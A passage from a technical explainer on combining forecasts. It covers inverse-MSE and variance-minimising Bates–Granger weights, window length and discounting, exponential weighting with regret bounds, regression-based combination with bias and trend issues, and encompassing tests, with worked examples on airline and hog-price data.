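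Inverse-MSE weighting gives each expert a weight proportional to the reciprocal of its mean squared error (MSE) over a window of past forecasts, so no weight can be negative. If two experts have MSEs of 4 and 9, they get weights of 9/13 and 4/13. The tuning constant is the window length $\nu$. A short window follows recent performance closely, while a long one averages out more of the chance variation.

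Taking account of correlation means estimating every entry of the covariance matrix over the same window,

$$\hat\sigma_{ij} = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{t=T-\nu+1}^{T} e_{i,t}\,e_{j,t},$$

and putting the estimates into the variance-minimising formula. For two experts, this is the earlier formula with sums of past squares and products in place of the true variances and covariance, as Clements writes it:

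$$\hat w_1 = \frac{\sum e_{2,t}^2 - \sum e_{1,t}e_{2,t}}{\sum e_{1,t}^2 + \sum e_{2,t}^2 - 2\sum e_{1,t}e_{2,t}}.$$

The window length has the same role as before but matters more here because there is more to estimate. For example, ten experts have ten error variances and 45 covariances. With fewer than ten past errors per expert, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula gives no weights.

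Another way to steady the weights is to move only part of the way from the old ones to the new ones:

$$w_{i,T+1} = \alpha\, w_{i,T} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1/S_i}{\sum_j 1/S_j}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the share of the old weight kept each period. If an expert had a weight of 0.5 and the latest window gives 0.7, the new weight is 0.52 with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 and 0.66 with an $\alpha$ of 0.2. This rule still needs a window length, but the window can be very short because the smoothing limits how far a single error can move the weights.

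A window treats an error from $\nu$ periods ago as fully relevant, but drops it completely one period later. Discounting replaces this sudden drop with a gradual one. The weights are again inversely proportional to $S_i$, but now

$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t e_{i,t}^2, \qquad \gamma \ge 1,$$

so each squared error counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it. At $\gamma = 1$ the whole record counts equally. At $\gamma = 1.1$ an error loses half its influence in about seven periods, and at $\gamma = 1.25$ in about three.

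The last of the five rules applies the same discounting to the covariance matrix,

$$\hat\sigma_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t e_{i,t}\,e_{j,t}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t},$$

and then uses the variance-minimising formula. A higher $\gamma$ lets the estimated correlations change faster, but bases them on fewer effective observations.

All five use squares and products of the errors without first subtracting the average error, so they treat a bias as inaccuracy. An expert who is always about 4 too low gets little weight, even if adding 4 to each of that expert's forecasts would make them the best in the group. Forecasters should therefore correct known biases before calculating the weights.

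Forecasts for several periods ahead add a delay. If a forecaster predicts a year ahead, the newest complete error available in January 2026 comes from a forecast made around January 2025. If the forecaster has since adopted a better model, the weights from the five rules cannot reflect the change yet.

### Two rules with one name

The term "Bates–Granger weights" can mean either inverse-MSE weights or the variance-minimising weights. In the R package ForecastComb, the function documented as *Bates/Granger (1969) Forecast Combination Approach* uses only the diagonal of the estimated error matrix. Christoph Weiss and Gernot Roetzer, who wrote the package, say that the approach ignores correlation because the full matrix is hard to estimate precisely. *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later* (Wallis, 2011) instead describes Bates and Granger's basic result as concerning the optimal, variance-minimising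 weight, which depends on the correlation.

Both uses of "Bates–Granger weights" have a basis in the 1969 article, but the weights can be very different. For experts with error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.8, the better expert gets a weight of 0.692 if the formula ignores the correlation and 1.235 if it includes it. A study reporting that "Bates–Granger weights" did well may therefore be evidence for using correlations or for ignoring them, depending on which formula it used.

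### What ignoring correlation costs

If two experts' forecast errors have variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, inverse-MSE weights give the combination an error variance of 4.05, which is 5 percent above the minimum of 3.86. The plain average has a variance of 4.75, so inverse-MSE weights achieve about four fifths of the possible improvement over it. The inverse-MSE combination is still slightly worse than the better expert's forecast alone, which has a variance of 4.

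That comparison assumes the true variances and covariance are known. With estimates, using the correlation has a cost too. If the errors are normal and independent from one period to the next, weights from the full covariance formula for two experts have an expected error variance of

$$V^*\left(1 + \frac{1}{\nu - 2}\right),$$

where $V^*$ is the smallest possible variance. This follows because estimating the weight is the same as fitting a regression line with one slope, and the error in the slope adds to the forecast error. With ten past errors, the variance rises from 3.86 to 4.34. Inverse-MSE weights are also noisy, but less so, and with ten errors they give roughly 4.17. With 30 errors the order is reversed, at 3.99 for the full formula against about 4.09. The two rules break even at about 17 errors, which is more than four years of quarterly forecasts.

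The break-even point depends on the example. If the two experts are equally accurate, equal weights are best whatever the correlation, so estimating the correlation can only make the combined forecast worse. With error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.8, ignoring the correlation raises the combined forecast's error variance by 26 percent, and even a fairly short record is enough to make the full formula worthwhile.

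Clemen reports that Bunn and Topping (1984) found by simulation that assuming uncorrelated errors improved the forecasts when there were fewer than 30 observations, the correlation was positive and the variances were roughly equal. Many real sets of experts meet these conditions.

### The airline forecasts

Bates and Granger tried their rules on two sets of monthly airline forecasts from Barnard's 1963 article. One set came from exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight. The other came from the method of George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, which fits a statistical model to the series' past values and past forecast errors. Their main conclusion is that the composite can have a lower MSE than either original forecast.

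They printed the errors for 1953, which are enough to show how the rules behave:

| Month | Exponential smoothing | Box–Jenkins | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| February | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| April | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| May | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −19.5 |
| July | −24 | 10 | −7 |
| August | −16 | 2 | −7 |
| September | −12 | −11 | −11.5 |
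| October | −9 | −10 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| December | −13 | −7 | −10 |
| MSE | 196 | 188 | 150 |

The plain average has an MSE 20 percent below that of the better forecast. In 1953, the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight, 0.475 on exponential smoothing and 0.525 on Box–Jenkins, would have lowered the MSE only from 150.0 to 149.9.

Setting the weights in real time would have been harder, because the more accurate method changed mid-year. Exponential smoothing had an MSE of 164 from January to June, against 289 for Box–Jenkins, but from July to December its MSE was 228, against 86 for Box–Jenkins. The next table shows the results of applying the five rules to the second half of the year, using only the errors already known each month. The window is six months, $\alpha$ is 0.5 with equal starting weights, and $\gamma$ is 1.25.

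| Rule | July weight on exponential smoothing | July error | MSE, July–December | MSE, August–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.500 | −7.0 | 94.1 | 103.1 |
| Inverse-MSE, window | 0.638 | −11.7 | 108.5 | 102.8 |
| Full covariance, window | 1.262 | −32.9 | 267.0 | 103.9 |
| Inverse-MSE, smoothed | 0.569 | −9.3 | 101.4 | 104.2 |
| Inverse-MSE, discounted | 0.636 | −11.6 | 106.8 | 101.2 |
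| Full covariance, discounted | 1.419 | −38.3 | 326.7 | 99.4 |

In the first half of the year, both forecasts had their largest errors in March, April and June. They missed in the same direction each time, and Box–Jenkins missed by more. The covariance rules therefore gave Box–Jenkins a negative weight. In July exponential smoothing was 24 too high and Box–Jenkins 10 too low, and the negative weight pushed the combined forecast further from the outcome than either forecast alone. A simple average of the two would have cancelled most of the error.

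July accounts for nearly all the difference between the rules, so these six months are weak evidence of which rule is best in general. They do show how negative weights can increase the error. The inverse-MSE rules also gave more weight to the wrong forecast in July, but they cannot give negative weights, so their combined forecasts stayed between the two originals.

### Tests on many series

In a much larger study in 1974, Newbold and Granger forecast each of 106 economic time series by the Box–Jenkins method, by Holt–Winters (exponential smoothing that allows for trend and season) and by stepwise autoregression, which predicts a series from a selection of its own past values. They then combined the forecasts using rules of the Bates and Granger type. Clemen summarises the result as practical advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights, because weighted averages that depended on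 estimated correlations performed poorly.

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) repeated the exercise as a follow-up to the M-competition, a contest in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. The paper tested five procedures for estimating weights, and two were better than the others. These two were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and an unweighted average of them. Wang and colleagues note that the results again favoured ignoring correlations, even though the study covered more series, more forecasts and several forecast horizons.

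The two studies agree, which is fairly strong evidence for ignoring correlation, given the number of series. But both combined statistical methods that extrapolated the same past data. Such methods tend to have positively correlated errors of similar size, and ignoring correlation also did better under those conditions in Bunn and Topping's simulations. The studies are weaker evidence about combining, for example, a model with a panel of well-informed people over a long and stable record.

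A formula that ignored the correlations between errors also worked well with a different type of expert, the four econometric models of US national product, according to Clemen's bibliography. To combine the four forecasts, Clemen and Winkler started from a model of jointly normal errors that allows for both dependence and unequal accuracy, then compared several variants.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Alternative Forecasting Combinations* (Russell and Adam, 1987) supports first choosing the best three to five of ten simple forecasting models, then weighting only those by the inverse of their MSE. Without this selection, inverse-MSE weighting gives quite a lot of weight to bad forecasts. If nine experts each have an MSE of 9 and the tenth has an MSE of 4, the best one gets only a fifth of the weight.

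### How much of the past to use

Suppose two experts are equally accurate and their errors are normal and uncorrelated. The right weights are one half each, but a short record will usually make one expert look better. Clemen mentions that Bates and Granger gave conditions under which an estimated weight follows a beta distribution, and this is such a case. The inverse-MSE weight has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{\nu+1})$, and its estimation noise raises the combination's expected error variance by a fraction $1/(\nu+1)$. For weights from the full covariance formula, the fraction is $1/(\nu-2)$, as above.

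| Errors in window | Standard deviation of inverse-MSE weight | Added variance, inverse-MSE | Added variance, full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.19 | 14% | 25% |
| 12 | 0.14 | 7.7% | 10% |
| 24 | 0.10 | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 1.6% | 1.7% |

For two equally good experts, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would not be unusual with a six-month window. A sixty-month window removes almost all of this noise if the experts' accuracy is stable for five years.

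With a long window, the weights adjust slowly when accuracy changes. Suppose expert 1 has an error variance of 4 and expert 2 has one of 9, and one month the variances swap. With a twelve-month window, the weights become roughly equal after six months, when the window contains as many new errors as old ones, and settle at their new values after a year. With a sixty-month window, expert 1 keeps the larger weight for about two and a half years after becoming the worse forecaster.

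Discounting involves the same compromise. At $\gamma = 1.1$ the estimated MSE is about as noisy as one from a window of 21 errors, since the equivalent window length is $(\gamma+1)/(\gamma-1)$. After a change, new errors make up half of the total weight in about 7 periods with discounting, compared with 10.5 for the window. But the old errors still have about 13 percent of the weight under discounting after 21 periods, when the window no longer contains any of them.

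Windows also make the weights jump when an extreme error enters or leaves. Suppose one expert's last twelve monthly squared errors add up to 48 and the other's add up to 108, so the first expert has a weight of 0.69. The first expert then misses by 20, while a squared error of 4 drops out of the window. The first expert's total rises to 444 and, if the other's stays at 108, the first expert's weight falls to 0.20. It remains low for a year, then jumps back up when the large error leaves the window, although nothing about the expert has changed that month. With discounting, the weight still drops suddenly after the large error, but it recovers gradually.

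No setting suits every case. Wang and colleagues cite Timmermann's 2006 finding that adaptive schemes make the weights more variable and work quite poorly if the variances and covariances are stable. They also cite Baumeister and Kilian (2015), who recommend rolling windows to handle structural change but warn against making them too short. The alternative is an expanding window, which uses the whole record to date and is the most accurate choice for a stable process.

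The combiner can choose $\nu$, $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ by trying several settings on past data, calculating each month's weights from earlier errors only, and picking the setting with the lowest MSE. That setting will have done best partly by luck, so its past MSE will usually be lower than its future MSE. A fair test needs later data that the combiner did not use to choose the setting.

Noisy weights were a practical problem with the short records of the 1980s. Kang (1986), in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts*, found very unstable weights in simulations and in forecasts of nominal US national product from four well-known forecasters. Another approach is to model the weights as changing over time, which requires regression methods.

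### Powers, ranks and wins

Several later rules change how strongly the weights respond to past accuracy. Stock and Watson (1998) made each forecast's weight inversely proportional to its MSE raised to a power $k$. Setting $k = 0$ gives the plain average, and $k = 1$ gives ordinary inverse-MSE weights. Higher values concentrate the weight on the forecasts with the lowest MSE.

Raising the inverse MSEs to a power $k$ above 1 can partly make up for ignoring correlation. With error variances of 4 and 9, setting $k = 2$ gives the better expert a weight of 81/97 = 0.835. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 0.857, and both weights give an error variance of 3.86 to two decimal places. The close match is a coincidence, but whenever two experts' errors are positively correlated, inverse-MSE weights give the better expert too little weight. However, a higher power also magnifies the noise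 in the estimated MSEs.

Ranks are less sensitive to extreme errors. Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006) ranked the experts by past accuracy and gave each a weight proportional to one over its rank. Two experts get 2/3 and 1/3, whether the better one is slightly or far ahead. One enormous error can lower an expert's rank, but its exact size has no further effect. The drawback is that the weights can take only a few values, and they jump when two experts with almost the same MSE swap ranks.

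In 1975, Derek Bunn proposed weighting each forecasting method by the probability that it will give the most accurate forecast next time. With two methods, the combiner can express an initial opinion as a number of imaginary past wins for each, then add a real win for the more accurate method after each outcome. Each method's weight is its share of all the wins. In the first half of 1953, exponential smoothing was closer than Box–Jenkins in all six months. If each had started with one imaginary win, exponential smoothing would have had a weight of 7/8 in July. Clemen reports that in Bunn's 1977 simulations this approach was preferable to the variance-minimising one with fewer than 10 observations, and possibly with fewer than 30. Counting wins ignores the size of the errors, which helps only while information about their size is unreliable.

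### Exponential weights

Computer scientists developed another way to set weights from past errors, in a field called prediction with expert advice. Its theory makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. They need not follow any probability law, and an opponent may even choose them to make the combination perform badly. The experts may also change without warning. Under these conditions, a method can guarantee that the combination will not do much worse than the best expert, but not that its forecasts will be accurate.

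Regret is the combination's total squared error minus that of the single best expert in hindsight. Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994) is a standard early work on methods that set weights from past errors. Kivinen and Warmuth's *Averaging Expert Predictions* (1999) analyses the version that takes a weighted average of numerical forecasts.

All experts start with equal weights. After each outcome, the rule multiplies every weight by a factor that shrinks with the expert's squared error, and rescales the weights to sum to one:

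$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\exp(-\eta\, e_{i,t}^2)}{\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_{j,t}\exp(-\eta\, e_{j,t}^2)}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ determines how quickly the weights change in response to errors. After many rounds, an expert's weight is proportional to $\exp(-\eta L_i)$, where $L_i$ is the expert's total squared error so far.

Suppose two experts forecast what fraction of a wind farm's capacity will be in use, so that all forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ be 1/2:

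| Round | Weight on A | Forecast A | Forecast B | Combined | Outcome | Squared errors: A, B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 1.0 | 0.010, 0.490, 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.536 | 0.7 | 0.010, 0.250, 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.336 | 0.2 | 0.090, 0.010, 0.018 |

After the first round, A's weight is multiplied by exp(−0.005) = 0.995 and B's by exp(−0.245) = 0.783. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives A a weight of 0.560. A's weight rises again after the second round, then falls slightly to 0.579 after the third, because B does better in that round. The combination's squared errors total 0.205 and A's total 0.110, so the regret is 0.095.

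Inverse-MSE weights would have shifted far more, giving A a weight of 0.98 after a single round, because they depend on the ratio of the experts' total squared errors, which can be extreme when there is little data. Exponential weights depend on the difference between the totals, which starts small and grows.

The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let $W_t$ be the sum over the experts of $\exp(-\eta L_i)$ after $t$ rounds, so that $W_0 = p$. From one round to the next, $W$ is multiplied by the weighted average of the factors $\exp(-\eta e_{i,t}^2)$. If no forecast can miss by more than $B$, and $\eta$ is at most $1/(2B^2)$, the function $\exp(-\eta(y-f)^2)$ is concave in the forecast $f$. The weighted average of its values is then no larger than its value at the averaged forecast, which is $\exp(-\eta e_{c,t}^2)$. Multiplying over $T$ rounds gives

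$$W_T \le p\,\exp(-\eta L_c),$$

where $L_c$ is the combination's total squared error. But $W_T$ is also at least as large as the best expert's own term, $\exp(-\eta L_{\min})$. Putting the two together and taking logarithms,

$$L_c - L_{\min} \le \frac{\ln p}{\eta} = 2B^2\ln p \quad\text{if } \eta = \frac{1}{2B^2}.$$

For the wind farm, $B$ is 1, so the bound with two experts is 2 ln 2 = 1.39. This is too loose to be useful after three rounds, when the regret is only 0.095. But the bound does not grow with the number of rounds. With ten experts it is 4.61, so after a thousand rounds the combination's MSE can exceed the best expert's by at most 0.0046. Increasing the number of experts from ten to a hundred only doubles the bound, to 9.21.

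The guarantee is much weaker for typical economic forecasts. If ten experts forecast growth each quarter and can miss by up to 5 percentage points, the bound is 2 × 25 × ln 10 = 115. Averaged over ten years of quarterly forecasts, this allows an MSE up to 2.9 above the best expert's, which could be a large part of the total MSE.

The larger difference from Bates and Granger's approach is that the exponential rule's bound refers only to the best single expert, while variance-minimising weights aim at the best combination, which can be much more accurate than every expert. Suppose A is always 0.2 too low and B always 0.3 too high. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a perfect forecast every time. Under the exponential rule, A's lead in total squared error grows by 0.05 each round, so A's weight approaches 1 and the combination ends up 0.2 too low, even though its regret stays within the bound.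 Inverse-MSE weights would settle at 9/13 and 4/13, and the forecast would be only 0.046 too low.

The same thing happens with random errors if one expert is permanently better. With error variances of 4 and 9, nearly all the weight eventually goes to the better expert, and the combination's error variance approaches 4. At a correlation of 0.5 this is slightly better than the 4.05 of inverse-MSE weights, but with uncorrelated errors it is much worse than the lowest achievable variance, 2.77. The weights concentrate because they act like Bayesian probabilities. If exactly one expert has independent, normal errors with mean zero and known variance $\sigma^2$, then setting $\eta = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ makes each expert's weight the probability that it is that expert. Over time these probabilities concentrate on a single expert, although the best combination may need several.

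Kivinen and Warmuth's exponentiated gradient method (1997) is a related rule whose regret is measured against the best fixed combination rather than the best single expert. It multiplies each weight by $\exp(2\eta\, e_{c,t} f_{i,t})$ before rescaling. If the combined forecast was too low, experts with higher forecasts gain weight, including those whose forecasts were too high. In the example of constant errors, this can move weight towards B when the combination is too low, even though A is more accurate. For forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, and a suitable learning rate, the regret against the best fixed set of non-negative weights is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln p}$. With two experts this allows up to 37 over a thousand rounds, compared with the bound of 1.39 against the best single expert. The bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess per round still goes to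 zero.

Exponential weights have a version of the window problem. An expert who has done badly for years may have a weight so close to zero that even a long run of excellent forecasts hardly raises it. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) solves this by redistributing a small share of every weight among the experts after each round, so the weight of an expert who suddenly improves can recover quickly. The method bounds the combination's regret relative to the best sequence of experts instead of one fixed expert, and the bound increases with the number of switches in that sequence.

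## Setting the weights by regression

Bates and Granger calculated their weights from forecast errors. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, instead regressed past outcomes on the experts' past forecasts and used the coefficients as weights. Regression picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over the past data. Crane and Crotty had proposed the idea in 1967, but Wang and colleagues credit the 1984 paper with giving it momentum. Regression also lets the combiner drop the assumptions that the weights sum to one and that the combination needs no constant.

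### Three regressions

For two experts, the most restricted version has no constant and weights that sum to one:

$$y_t = w f_{1,t} + (1-w) f_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The free regression lets the weights sum to anything,

$$y_t = w_1 f_{1,t} + w_2 f_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

and the free regression with a constant adds a fixed amount $a$ to every forecast:

$$y_t = a + w_1 f_{1,t} + w_2 f_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t.$$

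In each case $\varepsilon_t$ is the error of the combined forecast.

The sum-to-one regression gives the variance-minimising weights. To see this, subtract $f_{2,t}$ from both sides:

$$y_t - f_{2,t} = w(f_{1,t} - f_{2,t}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The left-hand side is expert 2's error, and the gap between the forecasts, $f_{1,t} - f_{2,t}$, equals $e_{2,t} - e_{1,t}$. The least-squares slope of a line through the origin is the sum of products divided by the sum of squares, so

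$$\hat w = \frac{\sum e_{2,t}(e_{2,t} - e_{1,t})}{\sum (e_{2,t} - e_{1,t})^2} = \frac{\sum e_{2,t}^2 - \sum e_{1,t}e_{2,t}}{\sum e_{1,t}^2 + \sum e_{2,t}^2 - 2\sum e_{1,t}e_{2,t}}.$$

Bates and Granger's full covariance rule gives the same formula over the same window. The equivalence still holds with more experts if one subtracts the last expert's forecast from the outcome and from all the other forecasts.

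### Biased and overreacting experts

Suppose sales are normally about 100, and two experts correctly sense whether they will be above or below that but exaggerate the difference:

| Period | Outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| 2 | 98 | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| 3 | 102 | 103 | 105 | 104 |
| 4 | 104 | 109 | 107 | 108 |

Both experts are unbiased and have an MSE of 11. The sum-to-one regression gives them half the weight each, which lowers the MSE only to 10, because the average forecast still moves twice as far from 100 as sales do. The free regression with a constant gives

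$$f_c = 50 + 0.25 f_A + 0.25 f_B,$$

which is exactly right in all four periods. The weights sum to one half, which halves the experts' reaction, and the constant of 50 brings the level back up to 100. The constant is essential here. Without it, weights summing to one half would give forecasts of around 50, so the free regression settles on weights summing to 0.998, and the MSE barely improves, to 9.96.

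The constant also removes bias. If A's forecasts were all 4 lower, the constant would rise to 51 and the weights would stay the same. The sum-to-one regression without a constant would instead cut A's weight from 0.5 to 0.1.

Clements also describes an intermediate version for when bias is the only problem, which adds a constant but still makes the weights sum to one. Correcting bias can change the weights a lot. In Bates and Granger's example of gas, electricity and water output, the best weight on the straight-line forecast was 0.16. Clements reports that it was −0.22 after correcting each forecast by its average past error.

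Weights can also sum to more than one. In the earlier example of four analysts who have each heard of a different extra order, the forecast that uses all their information is the sum of their forecasts minus 300. If ordinary sales are always 100, a free regression with a constant can produce this formula, with a weight of 1 on each analyst and a constant of −300.

Clements regards sum-to-one weights as justified if each forecast is efficient, meaning that a regression of the outcome on that forecast alone has a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. The four analysts are a counterexample. If their private pieces of news average zero and are unrelated, each analyst's forecast is efficient, but the best weights sum to four.

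### The hog-price test

Granger and Ramanathan tested the three regressions on forecasts of quarterly hog prices and concluded that free weights with a constant were best both in the data used for fitting and in later data. In *Exercise 11* (2016), a worked exercise for a forecasting course, Fomby runs a similar test on hog-price forecasts that Brandt and Bessler published in 1983. The forecasts come from an econometric model and an ARIMA model. Fomby fits the weights to the sixteen quarters from 1976 to 1979 and tests them on the eight quarters of 1980 and 1981. Fomby gives the weights and test results for all but the free regression without a constant. That row and the MSEs for 1976–79 were calculated by applying the same method to the published prices.

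| Method | Constant | Weight on econometric model | Weight on ARIMA | MSE 1976–79 | MSE 1980–81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econometric model alone | – | 1 | 0 | 17.97 | 40.26 |
| ARIMA alone | – | 0 | 1 | 10.97 | 30.64 |
| Plain average | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.91 | 31.02 |
| Sum-to-one regression | – | 0.158 | 0.842 | 10.72 | 29.81 |
| Free regression | – | 0.303 | 0.676 | 10.00 | 30.73 |
| Free regression with constant | 2.89 | 0.255 | 0.661 | 9.93 | 29.16 |

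The free regression with a constant did best in both periods. Fomby takes this as a sign that at least one model was biased, and the econometric model's forecasts were indeed 2.1 too high on average in the first period.

However, the test period's eight quarters are too few to show which of the two regressions is better, and the small margin between them depends on a single quarter. In the third quarter of 1980, the price jumped from 31.18 to 46.23, and every combination forecast about 35. Without that quarter, the MSE is 15.39 for the sum-to-one regression and 15.55 for the free regression with a constant.

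### Whether to free the weights

A free regression fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as a restricted one, because the restricted weights are also available to it. The lower MSEs for 1976–79 are therefore not evidence for free weights. In new data, each extra coefficient adds estimation noise. With four experts, twenty past quarters, normal errors and true restrictions, this noise raises the expected error variance by 19 percent for sum-to-one weights and by 35 percent for free weights with a constant. In this case, freeing the weights would have to lower the underlying error variance by about 12 percent before it improved the forecasts.

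Clemen and Winkler tested this with their four econometric models of US national product, forecasting two variables at four horizons and estimating the regressions from twenty past quarters. The free regression with a constant had a higher MSE than the plain average in six of the eight cases, and a higher MSE than the sum-to-one weights in five. Granger and Ramanathan had urged forecasters to replace weighted averages with free weights and a constant, but Clemen and Winkler wrote that their evidence ran counter to this advice.

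Other tests gave mostly similar results. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, found small gains from restricting the combination of the same four models' forecasts. Holden and Peel (1986), in *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, found that a restricted combination of econometric forecasts of UK growth and inflation beat both an unrestricted one and the plain average. *On the efficacy of constraints on the linear combination forecast model* also favours weights that sum to one, without a constant, for combining earnings forecasts from financial analysts and a statistical model.

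The combiner can also use the data to decide whether to impose the restrictions. Trenkler and Liski (1986) proposed an F-test of whether the restrictions worsen the fit by more than chance would explain. For the hog prices, imposing both restrictions raises the sum of squared errors from 158.9 to 171.5. This gives an F-statistic of 0.51, below the 3.8 needed to reject the restrictions at the 5 percent level. A combiner using this test would therefore have chosen the sum-to-one regression, even though the free one with a constant went on to do slightly better.

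Free weights make the most sense when the experts have a large, lasting bias or clearly overreact, and the record is long enough to measure these errors.

### Similar forecasts and trending series

If two forecasts are nearly identical, the regression has little information about how to divide the weight between them. For the sum-to-one regression with two experts, the standard error of the weight is roughly

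$$\sqrt{\frac{V^*}{nD}},$$

where $V^*$ is the smallest achievable error variance, $n$ the number of past errors and $D$ the variance of the gap between the forecasts. Suppose $n$ is 20 and the combined forecast typically misses by 2. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 0.15, but if the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.89. An estimated weight of 1.4 could then easily mean a true weight of 0.5.

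Such unstable weights do little harm while the two forecasts agree. The expected loss from estimation, $V^*/(n-2)$, does not depend on $D$. The weights become dangerous when forecasts that used to be close suddenly diverge, because the combination multiplies an unusually large gap by a badly estimated weight. In another of Clemen and Winkler's extreme cases, again with weights from five past quarters, two models forecast growth of about 12.4 percent and the other two forecast 8.91 and 8.95 percent. The latter two got weights of 5.98 and −0.91. The combined forecast was −5.2 percent, and actual growth was 13.1 percent.

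Free weights have a different problem when the series has a trend. If the weights sum to less than one, the constant can make up the difference only while the series stays at its past level. In the hog-price regression, the weights sum to 0.916. If prices doubled to about 90 and both models correctly forecast 90, the combination would forecast 85.3, while weights that sum to one would give 90.

One way to handle trending series is to regress changes in the outcome on changes in the forecasts. Clements suggests that regressing one forecast's error on the gap between the two forecasts may be better. If both forecasts follow the trend, neither the errors nor the gap has a trend, and the regression works normally. This regression is equivalent to restricting the weights to sum to one, so for trending series the restriction has an advantage beyond reducing noise.

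### Errors that persist

Francis Diebold warned in 1988 that regression-based combinations can have serially correlated errors, so that one period's error helps to predict the next. Weights that need not sum to one can cause this even if the experts' own errors are unpredictable. If the weights sum to 0.9, for example, the combined error includes a tenth of the outcome. Most economic series move slowly, so part of this error will persist.

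Diebold's remedy was to estimate the weights together with an ARMA model of the combined forecast's errors, which predicts each error from earlier errors and shocks. According to Wang and colleagues, this improved the combined forecasts. They also cite Coulson and Robins (1993), who got better results by adding the previous outcome to the regression.

A simpler version is to add a fraction $\gamma$ of the last error to the next combined forecast. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, tried this on Bates and Granger's 1953 airline example. The errors of the plain average have a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next. Adding half of the previous month's error lowers the MSE from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging the two forecasts achieved. The correction does not help every month. After an error of 20 in April, it raised the May forecast by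 10, which changed the May error from −3 to −13.

If the errors have variance $V$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbouring periods, the corrected forecast has an error variance of

$$V(1 + \gamma^2 - 2\gamma\rho).$$

The best fraction of the last error to add is $\gamma = \rho$, the correlation between successive errors. Adding half of the last error multiplies the variance by $1.25 - \rho$, so it helps only if the correlation is above 0.25. If successive errors are uncorrelated, it increases the variance by 25 percent. Clemen and Winkler's four models were mostly near this case, since most of their errors had autocorrelations very close to zero.

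The US Survey of Professional Forecasters gave Liu and Vasnev much more persistent errors. They combined six forecasters' predictions of the unemployment rate and measured accuracy from 2006 to 2019:

| Combination | MSE | MSE after adding half of the last error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.156 | 0.080 |
| Sum-to-one regression | 0.161 | 0.092 |

They also estimated the weights and $\gamma$ together, using

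$$y_{t+1} - \gamma y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i\,(f_{i,t+1} - \gamma f_{i,t}) + \xi_{t+1},$$

where $\xi_{t+1}$ is the part of the error that the last one does not predict. This gave an MSE of 0.083, better than correcting the regression afterwards, but still slightly worse than the corrected plain average.

The correction did worse for consumer prices, where adding half of the last error made almost no difference over the full record from 1981. It also failed during the COVID pandemic, when it carried half of each very large error into the next forecast. It raised the root mean squared error of the average unemployment forecast since 1969 by 16 percent, but lowered that error by 14 percent when 2020–2022 was excluded.

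### Testing whether an expert adds anything

A regression can also test whether a forecast is worth including. Expert 1's forecast encompasses expert 2's if the best weight on expert 2 is zero, so that adding expert 2 would not make the combination more accurate. According to Clements, this idea goes back to Nelson in 1972 and to Granger and Newbold in 1973, who called such a forecast conditionally efficient. The usual test regresses expert 1's error on the difference between the two errors:

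$$e_{1,t} = \lambda(e_{1,t} - e_{2,t}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The slope $\lambda$ is expert 2's weight in the sum-to-one combination. If it differs significantly from zero, expert 1 does not encompass expert 2. Adding a constant allows for bias.

In the hog-price data for the sixteen quarters of 1976–79, the econometric model's weight is 0.158 with a standard error of 0.264. The weight is 0.6 standard errors from zero, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that the ARIMA model encompasses the econometric one. The ARIMA model's weight of 0.842 is 3.2 standard errors from zero, so the test clearly rejects the reverse. The estimates are also within 1.3 standard errors of equal weights, so a test would not reject the plain average.

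A rejection shows that expert 2's forecast can help to correct expert 1's errors, possibly through a negative weight. Expert 2 may still be much less accurate than expert 1. If neither expert encompasses the other, there is a case for combining their forecasts.

Failing to reject a weight of zero is weak evidence that an expert is useless. In the earlier example with error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, the weaker expert's true weight is 1/7. The estimated weight would typically be two standard errors from zero only after about 108 past errors, or 27 years of quarterly forecasts. In this example, dropping the weaker expert does little harm, because it raises the error variance only from 3.86, with the best combination, to 4.

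### Weights that change over time

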